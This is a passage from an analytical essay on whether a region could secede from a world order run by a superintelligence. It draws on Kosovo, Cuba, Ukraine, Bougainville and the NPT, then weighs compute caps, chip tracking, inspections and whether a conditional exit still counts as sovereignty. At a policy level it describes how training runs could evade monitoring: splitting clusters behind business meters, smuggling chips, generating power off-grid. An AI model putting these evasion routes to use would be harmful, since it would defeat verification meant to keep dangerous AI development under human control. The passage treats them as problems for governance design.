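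On the constitutive view, a region becomes a state only if other states recognise it. Serbia refuses to recognise Kosovo, but about a hundred other states do. The first region to leave a singleton could be recognised only by the government it had just left, so that government could block its statehood by refusing.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Recognition comes after departure, but a laboratory could escape supervision on the day the region leaves. A region willing to go without recognition could refuse to give any assurances. Outsiders can press a new state to stop mistreating a minority, but they cannot take back a pathogen once it has been released. For the most dangerous activities, the order would therefore have to set conditions on departure itself, or keep some power to act inside a territory it did not yet recognise.

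### Earning sovereignty in stages

International lawyers call a departure in stages "earned sovereignty". In *Resolving Sovereignty-Based Conflicts*, Williams, Scharf and Hooper (2003) found it in eight recent peace plans and settlements, from Northern Ireland to East Timor. Under each one, the state and the territory share powers for a time, usually with an international body watching, and the territory builds its own institutions. A referendum or a negotiation then settles the territory's status.

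Three more elements are optional:

- **phased sovereignty**, in which powers pass to the territory gradually;
- **conditional sovereignty**, in which the territory must meet benchmarks before it gains more powers or a final status;
- **constrained sovereignty**, in which limits continue after independence, such as a foreign military presence or a ban on joining another state.

For example, the region could take over its courts and taxes in the first year and the supervision of its laboratories in the fifth, if inspectors had found its safety agency competent. This would show how the region behaved before the order gave up anything it could not get back.

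But benchmarks work best against dangers that shrink as institutions mature, such as careless laboratories. They work less well against cheaper AI training, because an agency that was good enough in the fifth year might face much more dangerous technology in the fifteenth. Some limits would probably have to continue after independence, so constrained sovereignty matters more here than in most of the cases Williams and colleagues had in mind.

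The cases they listed ended very differently. East Timor became independent in 2002 and Montenegro in 2006, both after referendums. South Sudan left Sudan in 2011 after an agreed transition and was in civil war by the end of 2013. Western Sahara never held its planned referendum. Williams and colleagues deny that earned sovereignty is a rule of customary law or a solution for every conflict, and they note that outsiders sometimes impose parts of it against one side's wishes.

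### What Europe asked of new states in 1991

On 16 December 1991, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were breaking up, the European Community's ministers agreed on common terms for recognising new states. The guidelines, published with the European Community's *Declaration on Yugoslavia* (1991), required a new state to:

- respect the rule of law, democracy and human rights;
- guarantee the rights of ethnic and national minorities;
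- leave frontiers alone unless it could change them peacefully and by agreement;
- accept "all relevant commitments with regard to disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation", and on regional stability;
- settle disputes over the break-up by agreement, using arbitration where appropriate.

The Yugoslav republics had one week to apply, and an arbitration commission would advise on their applications. They also had to promise that they had no territorial claims on a neighbouring Community member and would not use a name that implied one. This requirement was aimed at Macedonia, which shares its name with a region of Greece.

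The commission reported in January 1992 that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions but that Croatia's guarantees for minorities still fell short. The Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia within days but left Macedonia waiting because Greece objected to its name. Germany had already announced that it would recognise Croatia. Croatia therefore gained recognition despite falling short on minority protection, the issue that made its departure so risky.

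The guidelines also did not treat new and existing states fully equally. Most of them required new states to accept rules that existing states had also accepted, but Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons, and France did not itself join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until August 1992.

### Ukraine's warheads

The nuclear clause mattered most for Ukraine. When Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December 1991, their country held about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads, although Moscow kept the launch codes. *Additional Considerations Concerning the Ukraine* (1991), a list dated the next day, put safe control of nuclear weapons and support for arms treaties first, then free markets and a fair share of the Soviet debt.

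In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". Ukraine then held out for money and for protection against Russia. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States agreed to help pay for dismantling. This deal resembled the compensation in kind that Nozick's theory would require. The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996.

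The protection Ukraine received was much weaker. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the United Nations Security Council to help if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto any action the Council proposed. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

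The bargain worked as arms control, since three new states gave up nuclear weapons and the number of nuclear powers did not grow. But it failed to protect Ukraine, because Russia, which had received the warheads, broke its promise. Nobody can know whether keeping the warheads would have deterred Russia. Ukraine could not launch them in 1991, and trying to gain control of them would have brought heavy pressure from Washington as well as Moscow.

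The commitment problem that Butt describes was reversed in Ukraine, where the new state, after giving up its warheads, could not hold a stronger neighbour to its promise. A region that surrendered its chips and laboratories to a superintelligence could not hold the superintelligence to its promises either, and the region would probably know what had happened to Ukraine.

### Limits with and without an end: Kosovo and Cuba

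After NATO's intervention in 1999, the United Nations ran Kosovo under a policy called "standards before status", which postponed the question of independence until local institutions had improved. According to Knoll (2009), in *The Kosovo Status Process and the Prospect of Sovereignty*, Kosovo's status remained unresolved for more than eight years. The International Crisis Group had argued for an intermediate form of sovereignty there, citing the "earned recognition" of Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia as a precedent. The word "earned" does not fit well with how the European Community had treated Croatia and Macedonia.

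In 2007, the United Nations envoy Martti Ahtisaari set out terms for Kosovo's supervised independence, which Kosovo accepted when it declared independence in February 2008. Its security force could have at most 2,500 active members and 800 reservists, with no tanks, heavy artillery or offensive aircraft. A full review of these limits could take place only after at least five years. Kosovo could not unite with another state, and an international representative could annul its laws and dismiss its officials.

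The states overseeing Kosovo ended their supervision in September 2012. In December 2018 Kosovo's parliament voted to turn its security force into an army of 5,000, with 3,000 reservists, over ten years. Serbia protested and NATO's secretary general called the decision ill-timed, but nobody prevented it. Accepting the terms was supposed to earn Kosovo recognition, but the governments that set them could not deliver all of it. Serbia and Russia oppose Kosovo's membership of the United Nations, and it has not won a seat.

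Cuba's terms were harsher and much vaguer. The United States had occupied the island since Spain's defeat in 1898, and in March 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which set the price of ending the occupation. (Cuba was leaving Spain's empire and not the United States, so Washington was an overseer here and not the remainder.) Cuba had to promise:

- to make no treaty that would impair its independence, and to let no foreign power gain control of any part of the island;
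- to take on no public debt that its ordinary revenue could not service;
- to sell or lease land to the United States for naval stations;
- to let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty".

Cuba's constitutional convention accepted the amendment by 16 votes to 11, knowing that American troops would otherwise stay. Leonard Wood, the American general who governed the island in 1901, wrote to Theodore Roosevelt that the amendment left Cuba little or no independence. The occupation ended in 1902, but the United States governed Cuba again from 1906 to 1909 and landed troops in 1912 and 1917.

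Kosovo could check whether it was within its limits by counting its soldiers. Under the Platt Amendment, the United States decided what an adequate government was, so Cuban ministers could not know which budget or riot would lead it to send marines. The amendment also had no end date. It lasted until 1934, when the United States agreed to a new treaty, and even that treaty kept the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on a lease that Cuba cannot end by itself.

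If the order said it would intervene whenever the region became "unsafe", it would repeat the Cuban clause. A cap on computing power or a list of forbidden experiments would be closer to Kosovo's limits. The region could obey rules like these because it could check its own compliance, though how many it could accept and still be independent is a separate question.

### Bougainville's disarmament and the vote of December 2026

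Bougainville, a group of islands in Papua New Guinea with about 370,000 people, disarmed under a peace agreement and is still waiting for independence. About 15,000 people died in the civil war that the agreement settled. The agreement, which is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 October 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001), combined autonomy, a weapons disposal plan and a referendum ten to fifteen years after the election of the first autonomous government.

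The weapons plan spared either side from having to give up everything before the other acted. Former fighters put their guns into containers with two locks. Their commander held one key and United Nations observers held the other. The constitutional changes that created autonomy took legal effect only after the observers had verified that the weapons were inside. Papua New Guinea withdrew its soldiers and mobile police area by area and promised not to send them back.

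United Nations officials told the Security Council in August 2003 that they had certified the plan's second stage after weighing the risks of going ahead against those of not doing so. In 2005 the United Nations reported that the parties had completed the plan and destroyed more than 2,000 arms.

The Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Weapons Disposal* reports that the plan did not remove every weapon. The Me'ekamui, an armed faction that had not signed the agreement, kept its weapons. Some commanders did not destroy guns they had put into containers, and fighters later used them in a local conflict that killed scores of people between 2006 and 2011. Others repaired weapons left over from the Second World War or brought them in from Solomon Islands. In June 2015 Bougainville's president warned that the national parliament, which had the final say on independence, could use the remaining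 weapons as a reason to refuse it.

In Bougainville's 2019 referendum, 97.7 percent of voters chose independence. On 2 December 2026, parliament voted by 81 to 25 against recognising the result, Pal and Craymer (2026) reported for Reuters in *Papua New Guinea parliament votes against Bougainville region’s independence bid*. Recognition needed the support of three-quarters of lawmakers under rules the government had set, according to Islands Business' *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville independence vote*. The peace agreement's section on the referendum gives parliament the final decision but does not specify a majority. The motion would have failed under a simple majority too, but Bougainville's president, Ishmael Toroama, had already objected to the procedure. Islands Business' *PNG parliament breached deal, says Toroma* (2026) reported in June that he regarded parliament's order on the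 referendum results as a breach of the deal.

Weapons do not seem to have been the deciding issue when Papua New Guinea rejected independence for Bougainville. The Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence* describes a debate about national unity and whether Bougainville was ready to govern itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* also reports fears of setting a precedent for other restive regions and of losing Bougainville's minerals, which include copper and gold worth billions of dollars. Disarmament could not have answered these old objections to secession.

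Prime Minister James Marape has proposed another fifteen years of greater self-government. The question could then return to parliament in 2041, forty years after the peace agreement. Toroama promised to pursue independence anyway, as PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026) reported the next day. His government aims to expand its self-rule in 2027 and become fully sovereign by 2030.

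The agreement did bring more than two decades of peace between the two sides, and both governments still say they want to talk. Its weakness was that Bougainville had to meet conditions for independence, but even if it met all of them, the people it wanted to leave could still vote to refuse. An AI-governed order that offered exit on those terms would supervise a region for a long time and then decide again whether it could leave. The offer would be worth accepting only if meeting the conditions gave the region a right to leave.

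### Leaving the agreement afterwards

A state can also accept limits and later renounce them. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The withdrawing state judges whether the events are serious enough.

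North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, after expelling international inspectors, it revived the withdrawal, blaming American hostility, and said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

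The treaty's notice period was meant to give others time to respond. They had almost four years before the test and still did not stop it. With AI, the time to respond might be much shorter, since a region that already had the chips might train a dangerous model within a normal notice period.

Several governments have since proposed making withdrawal harder to exploit. Security Council Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, leaves the right to withdraw in place but attaches consequences to it:

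- the Council would take up any notice of withdrawal without delay;
- a state would remain responsible for violations it had committed as a member;
- suppliers of nuclear material and equipment should require the right to take them back from a state that ended its safeguards agreement.

The last of these would work fairly well for computing hardware. The order could lease advanced chips to the region on condition that the region return them if it renounced its limits. This arrangement would work badly for software and scientific knowledge, because the region could return the original and keep a copy.

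The treaty's members also accepted unequal terms. Five states may keep nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and states without these weapons have complained for decades that the five have not done enough. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so an unequal agreement can last a long time if most members think they are safer inside it.

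### Terms a region could reasonably accept

The four territories had very different kinds of bargain.

| Case | Who else accepted limits | How long the limits lasted | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1901 | Nobody | No end date; mostly ended in 1934 | Ended the occupation, then returned |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Three powers, on their conduct but not their arsenals | No end date | Russia broke its promises |
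| Kosovo, 2008 | Nobody | Supervision until 2012; review of the force after five years | Ended supervision, but could not deliver full recognition |
| Bougainville, 2001 | Papua New Guinea, which withdrew its forces | Disposal plan complete in 2005 | Allowed the referendum, then rejected the result |

Equal obligations are easier to defend, because a group cannot complain that it has lost what everyone else keeps. In biology, the order could ban the same experiments everywhere and let the region's scientists inspect laboratories elsewhere, just as the order's inspectors would visit the region's. It could not do the same for AI, because its ruler is the most dangerous AI in existence, and if the region could build an equal, the order would no longer be a singleton. The computing limits would therefore always be one-sided, even if the order offered something in exchange, such as medicines and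 the use of its own models.

By default, the limits should probably have a set review date, as in Kosovo. The danger might be greater on that date than when the region left, so each limit could lapse unless the order showed that the activity was still dangerous. This would keep necessary limits in place without making the region prove indefinitely that it was harmless, though someone would still have to judge the evidence.

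The order of the exchange matters at least as much. Ukraine gave up its warheads in return for written assurances. Bougainville's fighters did better at first, because the law changed only when their guns were in storage containers. A region could likewise store its surplus chips under two keys and release them for destruction only after its independence had taken legal effect. The two-key lock would not protect the region from a superintelligence willing to use force, but it would make a breach obvious to everyone else.

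Wellman thinks a rich region that leaves may owe continuing payments to the poorer state it leaves behind, as a rich spouse may after a divorce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that courts enforce divorce settlements, whereas no international body could make a new state keep paying. A superintelligence could make the region pay, which would answer that objection. But it would also be harder to hold the other side to the settlement, because no court could enforce it against the superintelligence.

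### Where the analogy breaks down

These overseers were governments with rivals, voters and other concerns, which often helped the weaker side. The United States gave up the Platt Amendment partly because it wanted better relations with the rest of Latin America. When Kosovo decided to build an army, the United States, the most powerful of its former overseers, publicly supported it. A superintelligence might enforce a condition indefinitely, so the region could not count on an unjust one being dropped, and a written end date would matter more to the region than it did to Kosovo.

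Outsiders were also involved in most of these bargains. United Nations observers held the second key in Bougainville, and other governments sent Ukraine weapons when Russia broke its promises. Under a worldwide order there would be no outsiders. Regions that had already left could perhaps witness the next agreement and hold its keys, but the first region to leave would have to trust the order's own institutions.

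The region might be safer than Ukraine was in one respect. Russia wanted Ukrainian land, but a singleton would have little use for the region's land, so it would have less reason to break its promise, even if nobody could punish it.

The conditions would also have to work far better than most of these did. The observers in Bougainville could reasonably certify a plan that left some guns in circulation, because refusing would have risked the whole peace. The remaining guns killed scores of people. An order that feared an engineered germ could not accept the same failure rate, because a germ from one hidden laboratory could kill many millions.

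## Whether compliance could be checked, and a breach stopped in time

If an AI-governed order could see a dangerous project from outside the region, and stop it before anyone finished it, the order would lose its best reason for refusing independence. If it could do neither, the region's promises would reassure nobody. Those who would refuse exit and those who would allow it on conditions therefore disagree partly about how long things take. As far as safety goes, exit is tolerable when

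*time to detect a breach + time to respond < time to build the dangerous thing*

Suppose a forbidden project takes 120 days. If the order notices the project after 60 days and can shut it down in another 10, it has 50 days to spare. But if inspectors visit only twice a year, the project could begin and end between visits.

Detection depends partly on luck, so no order could be certain of passing this test every time. A 5 percent chance of missing a project might be acceptable with one independent region, but the same chance in each of hundreds of regions would be reckless, because the risks add up.

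### Danger signals in 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called for any plan to provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other countries to act.

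The consultants unanimously rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone. Much of the work of producing atomic energy is the same for peaceful purposes as for bombs, so such a treaty would depend mainly on each government's good faith. They cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium plant would take 300 inspectors. They also doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work, or that inspectors could find a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

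*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead that an international authority should own the uranium, the plants and the stockpiles, and spread them among several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but the report said this would be "a clear signal of warlike intent", and that other countries would be able to respond. The Soviet Union opposed the American plan that grew out of this proposal, so the idea was never tested.

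An order could treat the region's largest data centre in the same way. If staff from both sides ran it together, the region could not take it over without expelling the order's staff, which would raise the alarm. Some of the consultants' objections to inspection would also matter less if a superintelligence did the inspecting, because it would not get bored and would probably know more about the work than the operators. The consultants' worries about foreigners prying into industrial secrets would remain.

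### Limits on chips and training

The consultants could build a plan around uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Specialised chips play a similar role in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make their memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Outsiders can therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

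The most detailed plan for doing so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid the AI-governed order itself, so using its methods on a region that had left such an order is an inference. Its main rules are:

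- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training with more than 10^22 needs approval in advance.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, must keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days.
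- Inspectors, cameras and power measurements show what the chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that nobody can check stay switched off.
- A country must open a suspect site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year.

An inspection would require consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also run its own intelligence effort, which the other could not veto.

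A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips. If credible evidence showed that one of them was trying to build a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms are much stricter than the nuclear treaty that North Korea left. A region could have a large stock of AI chips under these terms only if it let inspectors monitor the chips.

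Aguirre would build some limits into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Existing chips are not secure enough for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to have physical access.

### Large sites are visible and small ones are slow

A large cluster can finish a forbidden training run quickly, but it is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images missed every site below that size in its sample. But *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) shows that even a small cluster uses a noticeable amount of electricity. The table combines these findings with training times from Scher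 and colleagues.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Draws about 130 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Large cooling towers or chillers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Uses as much power as about 20 American homes |

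A region with 100,000 chips could exceed the training limit within hours of expelling its inspectors. The limit is deliberately cautious, but even a training run a hundred times the limit would take that cluster only about twelve days. The order could not safely wait for training to start, so it would have to limit how many chips the region gathered, since buying chips and building a data centre takes much longer and leaves records.

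The region could also pass the test when it left and later fail it without adding any chips, because algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a training run that takes 117 days now would take 39 days next year and 13 the year after. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, and would let the head of their technical body tighten the limits with immediate effect for thirty days.

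Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with a research ban, some aimed at secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. A region of two million people would have very few such researchers, but developing a new idea might take only a handful of them and ordinary computers.

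The treaty also concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues did not think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to need the same control once trained. People leaving an AI-governed order might take far more capable models with them, and Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to check what an existing model is doing than to check whether someone is training a new one.

### Finding hidden chips

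Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as ever smaller clusters become dangerous. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Security features in chips would not help with this search because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges, they reveal nothing about data centres that lack them.

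If outsiders control the supply of new chips, they need to search thoroughly for existing chips only once, when an agreement begins. The order could search the region before independence, while it still had full authority there. A superintelligence that had governed for years might already know where every chip was. The million missing chips are therefore a bigger problem for governments that start checking one another today than for an order granting a region independence.

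Parshall proposes random inspections to catch what the first search misses. Someone might split a training run among many small clusters, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. If there are *k* clusters and inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the places where a cluster could be, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. Splitting the run into more clusters makes each one harder to notice but raises the chance that inspectors find at least one.

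In the United States, about 235,000 sites could hide a 16-chip cluster in this way. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 clusters to finish within two years, and fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them in that time. A run of 10^25 would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 visits American workplace safety inspectors make annually.

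A small region would be much easier to cover. If it had as many suitable sites per person as the United States, it would have about 1,400. About 140 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run split among 13 clusters, and about 650 would be enough to find a single cluster.

These figures depend on inspectors recognising a cluster when they visit it, the operator taking power from the grid, and the meter readings being accurate. If the region's government was the one cheating, the order could not count on accurate readings, and the government could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for about 100,000 H100s.

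Utilities have nevertheless found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The electricity company compared the power it sent down each line with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Secret projects also need people. Parshall estimates that 130 small clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians and building staff might notice the clusters too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that checks on personnel could still work even if training were widely spread out, because that would involve many accomplices. Offering money and safety to anyone who reports a hidden cluster might expose it sooner than satellites would.

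### Threatening to disable a project

Detecting a breach helps only if someone acts to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. A state that saw a rival close to succeeding would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it at first and eventually by bombing its data centres. Because every state could expect this, none would have much reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

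A departed region could not disable the singleton's superintelligence, so the threat would not be mutual and the arrangement would amount to policing by the stronger side. But the singleton could respond to a breach very quickly, because it surrounds the region and could cut power lines, or switch off chips remotely if it had built in the means before the region left. Nearly all the time needed to stop a breach would then be spent detecting it.

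Sabotage works best against a large data centre, which takes a long time to build and cannot be moved. It is much less effective after training, when anyone can copy the finished model onto a few drives and hide them. The order would therefore have to act before training ended, probably on incomplete evidence, and might destroy a data centre that was being used to design medicines.

Scher and colleagues try to limit such mistakes. Their draft requires a country that uses force to have credible evidence, keep its action proportionate, and publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop. The country may not annex territory or change the other side's government. The council reviews the action, but possibly only after the attack.

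The threat also has to be believable to the person thinking of cheating. In the standard model that Parshall uses, a rational cheat goes ahead only if the chance of being caught is less than *gain* / (*gain* + *penalty*). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection deters cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be at least 90 percent. The region's government might do this calculation and comply, but a cult would not.

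### Biological weapons leave fewer signs

A laboratory could grow a dangerous germ without a power station or cooling towers, and nothing in biology is as scarce as uranium or as hard to make as an advanced chip.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no inspectors of its own, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Western governments suspected the cause, but they learned how large the programme was only when its scientists began to defect in 1989. If it took that long to detect a programme employing so many people, an AI-governed order could not count on noticing a team of five.

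The order could watch for purchases of synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment, but a region with its own biotechnology industry might make both. The order could also test waste water near laboratories, but a careful team would sterilise its waste. The best source of information might be a worried colleague, as with the Soviet programme.

For a germ, the deadline in the test is usually its release. An order that had prepared for outbreaks would have longer, until it could no longer stop the epidemic. Preparation outside the region would therefore partly substitute for inspectors inside it.

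### Five levels of checking

The order could choose how closely to watch the region of two million people. Five levels are possible, each adding to the one before.

Without any checks, the order could rely only on what it observed from outside. It would probably see a data centre of 10,000 chips, a missile factory or a large fleet of drones, but it would miss a cluster of 1,000 chips and almost any misuse of a laboratory.

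Border controls would let the order search cargo for chips, chip-making machines and dangerous biological samples. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet build a secret factory for advanced chips, so these searches would stop the region's computing from growing much. The searches would miss chips already in the region, software sent over a network and germs grown from local material. Smugglers would also get some chips through. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

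The next level is declared computing with periodic inspection. The region would register its chips, and inspectors would count them every 90 days and visit other sites at random. They would notice missing chips and would probably find a network of hidden clusters within a year or two. But a declared cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in twelve days, between visits. Sealed cameras and power meters that kept recording after the inspectors left would close much of that gap. Periodic visits to laboratories would uncover careless practices, but a team making a weapon could clean up before the inspectors came.

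Resident inspectors would work every day in the large data centres and the riskiest laboratories, much as two federal inspectors do at each American nuclear power plant. They could notice a forbidden training run within hours, and expelling them would be a warning like the one the consultants described in 1946. Laboratory staff could also confide in them. The inspectors would miss a small cluster or a makeshift laboratory elsewhere, and someone might deceive or bribe them. If the order had counted the region's chips before independence and kept their number low, this level of inspection would probably pass the test for training new models. It would not catch somebody using an existing model on a few unregistered chips.

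Continuous AI monitoring of all computing, through software on every machine that reported to the order, could spot a small training run or a request for help with a weapon almost immediately. It would miss unregistered machines and laboratory work that needed no computer. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they think it would be morally undesirable. A region that had left the order would also have little privacy from its former government.

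Even this level would not remove the biological danger, because a skilled team could grow a dangerous germ without a computer. Placing resident inspectors in the laboratories and preparing for outbreaks elsewhere would reduce that danger more than monitoring everyone's computers. Some risk from a hidden laboratory would remain, but that risk would also exist if the region had never left.

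## Whether strict conditions leave a real right to secede

Suppose the region of two million people votes to leave because its people want human beings to make the final decisions. The order agrees, but the superintelligence will keep inspecting the region's laboratories, limiting its computing and stepping in when it sees a danger. The region would have its own flag and parliament, but it would still answer to the superintelligence on the questions its people probably care about most.

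The region gains more from independence if the order had governed more of its affairs. If the superintelligence ran its courts, schools and hospitals, the region would take all of those back. But if the superintelligence enforced only security rules, as Bostrom's singleton might, and the conditions for leaving kept them all in force, independence would change little beyond the region's legal status. The superintelligence could then let every region secede and give up almost no control.

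### The parts of sovereignty

The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as the highest authority over citizens and subjects, as Wehberg (1959) recounts in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*. That makes it sound like something a government either has or lacks. In practice it consists of several powers that different governments can hold or share:

- making law;
- enforcing it, through police, courts and prisons;
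- controlling territory, including its resources and the people and goods that cross its borders;
- defence;
- foreign relations, such as making treaties;
- changing who holds any of these powers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups may claim full jurisdiction over a territory, limited jurisdiction, or a share in joint jurisdiction. A region and an order could therefore bargain over each power separately. Some states have gone decades without one of these powers. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) notes that protected states usually could not make treaties, and that the protecting state made them on their behalf.

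The power to change the arrangement matters most because it protects a region's other powers. Kosovo governed itself within Yugoslavia until Slobodan Milošević ended its autonomy in 1989. A region under a superintelligence would be just as vulnerable, however many powers it held, if the superintelligence could take them back whenever it chose.

A ruler can also keep the title to sovereignty after losing the powers that go with it. Crete governed itself from the end of the 1890s, under an Ottoman sultan who ruled it in name only. When France and Greece later quarrelled over the island's lighthouses, the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1937 that Crete had remained under Ottoman sovereignty. One dissenting judge, S. P. Séfériadès, listed powers "without which no sovereignty can be described as such", including taxation, education, prisons and the police. Another, Manley Hudson,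 wrote of "a ghost of a hollow sovereignty". The region worries about the opposite case, in which it gets the title but the superintelligence keeps the powers.

### When a right has become empty

The simplest test is whether the new government keeps the central powers on the list. The test can't require all of them, because Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still considered a state. But Costa Rica chose this itself and could raise an army again, while the region could not.

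Lawyers had to apply a test of this kind to Austria. After the First World War, Article 88 of the Treaty of Saint-Germain barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the League of Nations. The article, which *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion* reproduces, also made Austria promise to avoid any act that might compromise its independence "directly or indirectly or by any means whatever". Austria made similar promises in a 1922 Geneva protocol in return for a loan. In 1931 it agreed with Germany to plan a customs union.

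According to Hansard (1931), the record of the British parliament, the Permanent Court decided by eight votes to seven that the union would break the Geneva protocol. Yet the Court also said it was arguable that Austria's independence was "not strictly speaking endangered", in a passage that Adatci and the other dissenting judges quoted. In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, Anzilotti reached the majority's conclusion for different reasons. He held that a state remains independent, however heavy its obligations, as long as they do not place it under another state's legal authority.

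Under Anzilotti's test, a region that accepted a cap on chips would still be independent, because the cap is an obligation, but a power to annul the region's laws would put it under the order's authority. The problem is that a region with no computing, laboratories or army could also count as independent, as long as it had promised to do without them and nobody could give it orders.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a test based on power instead of legal form. For him, people are free when nobody else is able to interfere in their choices at will, which he calls non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a colony that an empire mostly leaves alone but could interfere with whenever it liked. If the colonists win independence and their own government passes more laws than the empire did, they are still freer than before. Joseph Priestley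 made the same argument about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, saying that a parliament that could make them pay one penny could make them pay "the last penny they have".

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends this to whole peoples. If an outsider can dictate to a state, its citizens don't fully control it, so they are not free either. His rough test is whether a people's representatives can talk straight with those of other peoples, without sounding like supplicants or masters. Pettit assumes a world of states, so applying his test to a superintelligence is an inference. But the region's ministers might well choose their words carefully in front of a neighbour that could shut down their data centre on its own judgment.

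If this test is applied strictly, even a group that left without conditions would fail it, because a singleton could interfere at will with any neighbour. Rost argues that a superintelligence dominates people because of the gap in capability, and that a formal right to override it doesn't help people who can't use it in practice. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the conditions leave no real right to secede.

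A fairer comparison is between the region's position with and without the conditions. An open-ended power to intervene leaves the region worse off, because it makes lawful what would otherwise have been aggression. A precise clause could leave the region better off if the order also promised never to intervene for any other reason, and if the superintelligence's design ensured that it kept this promise.

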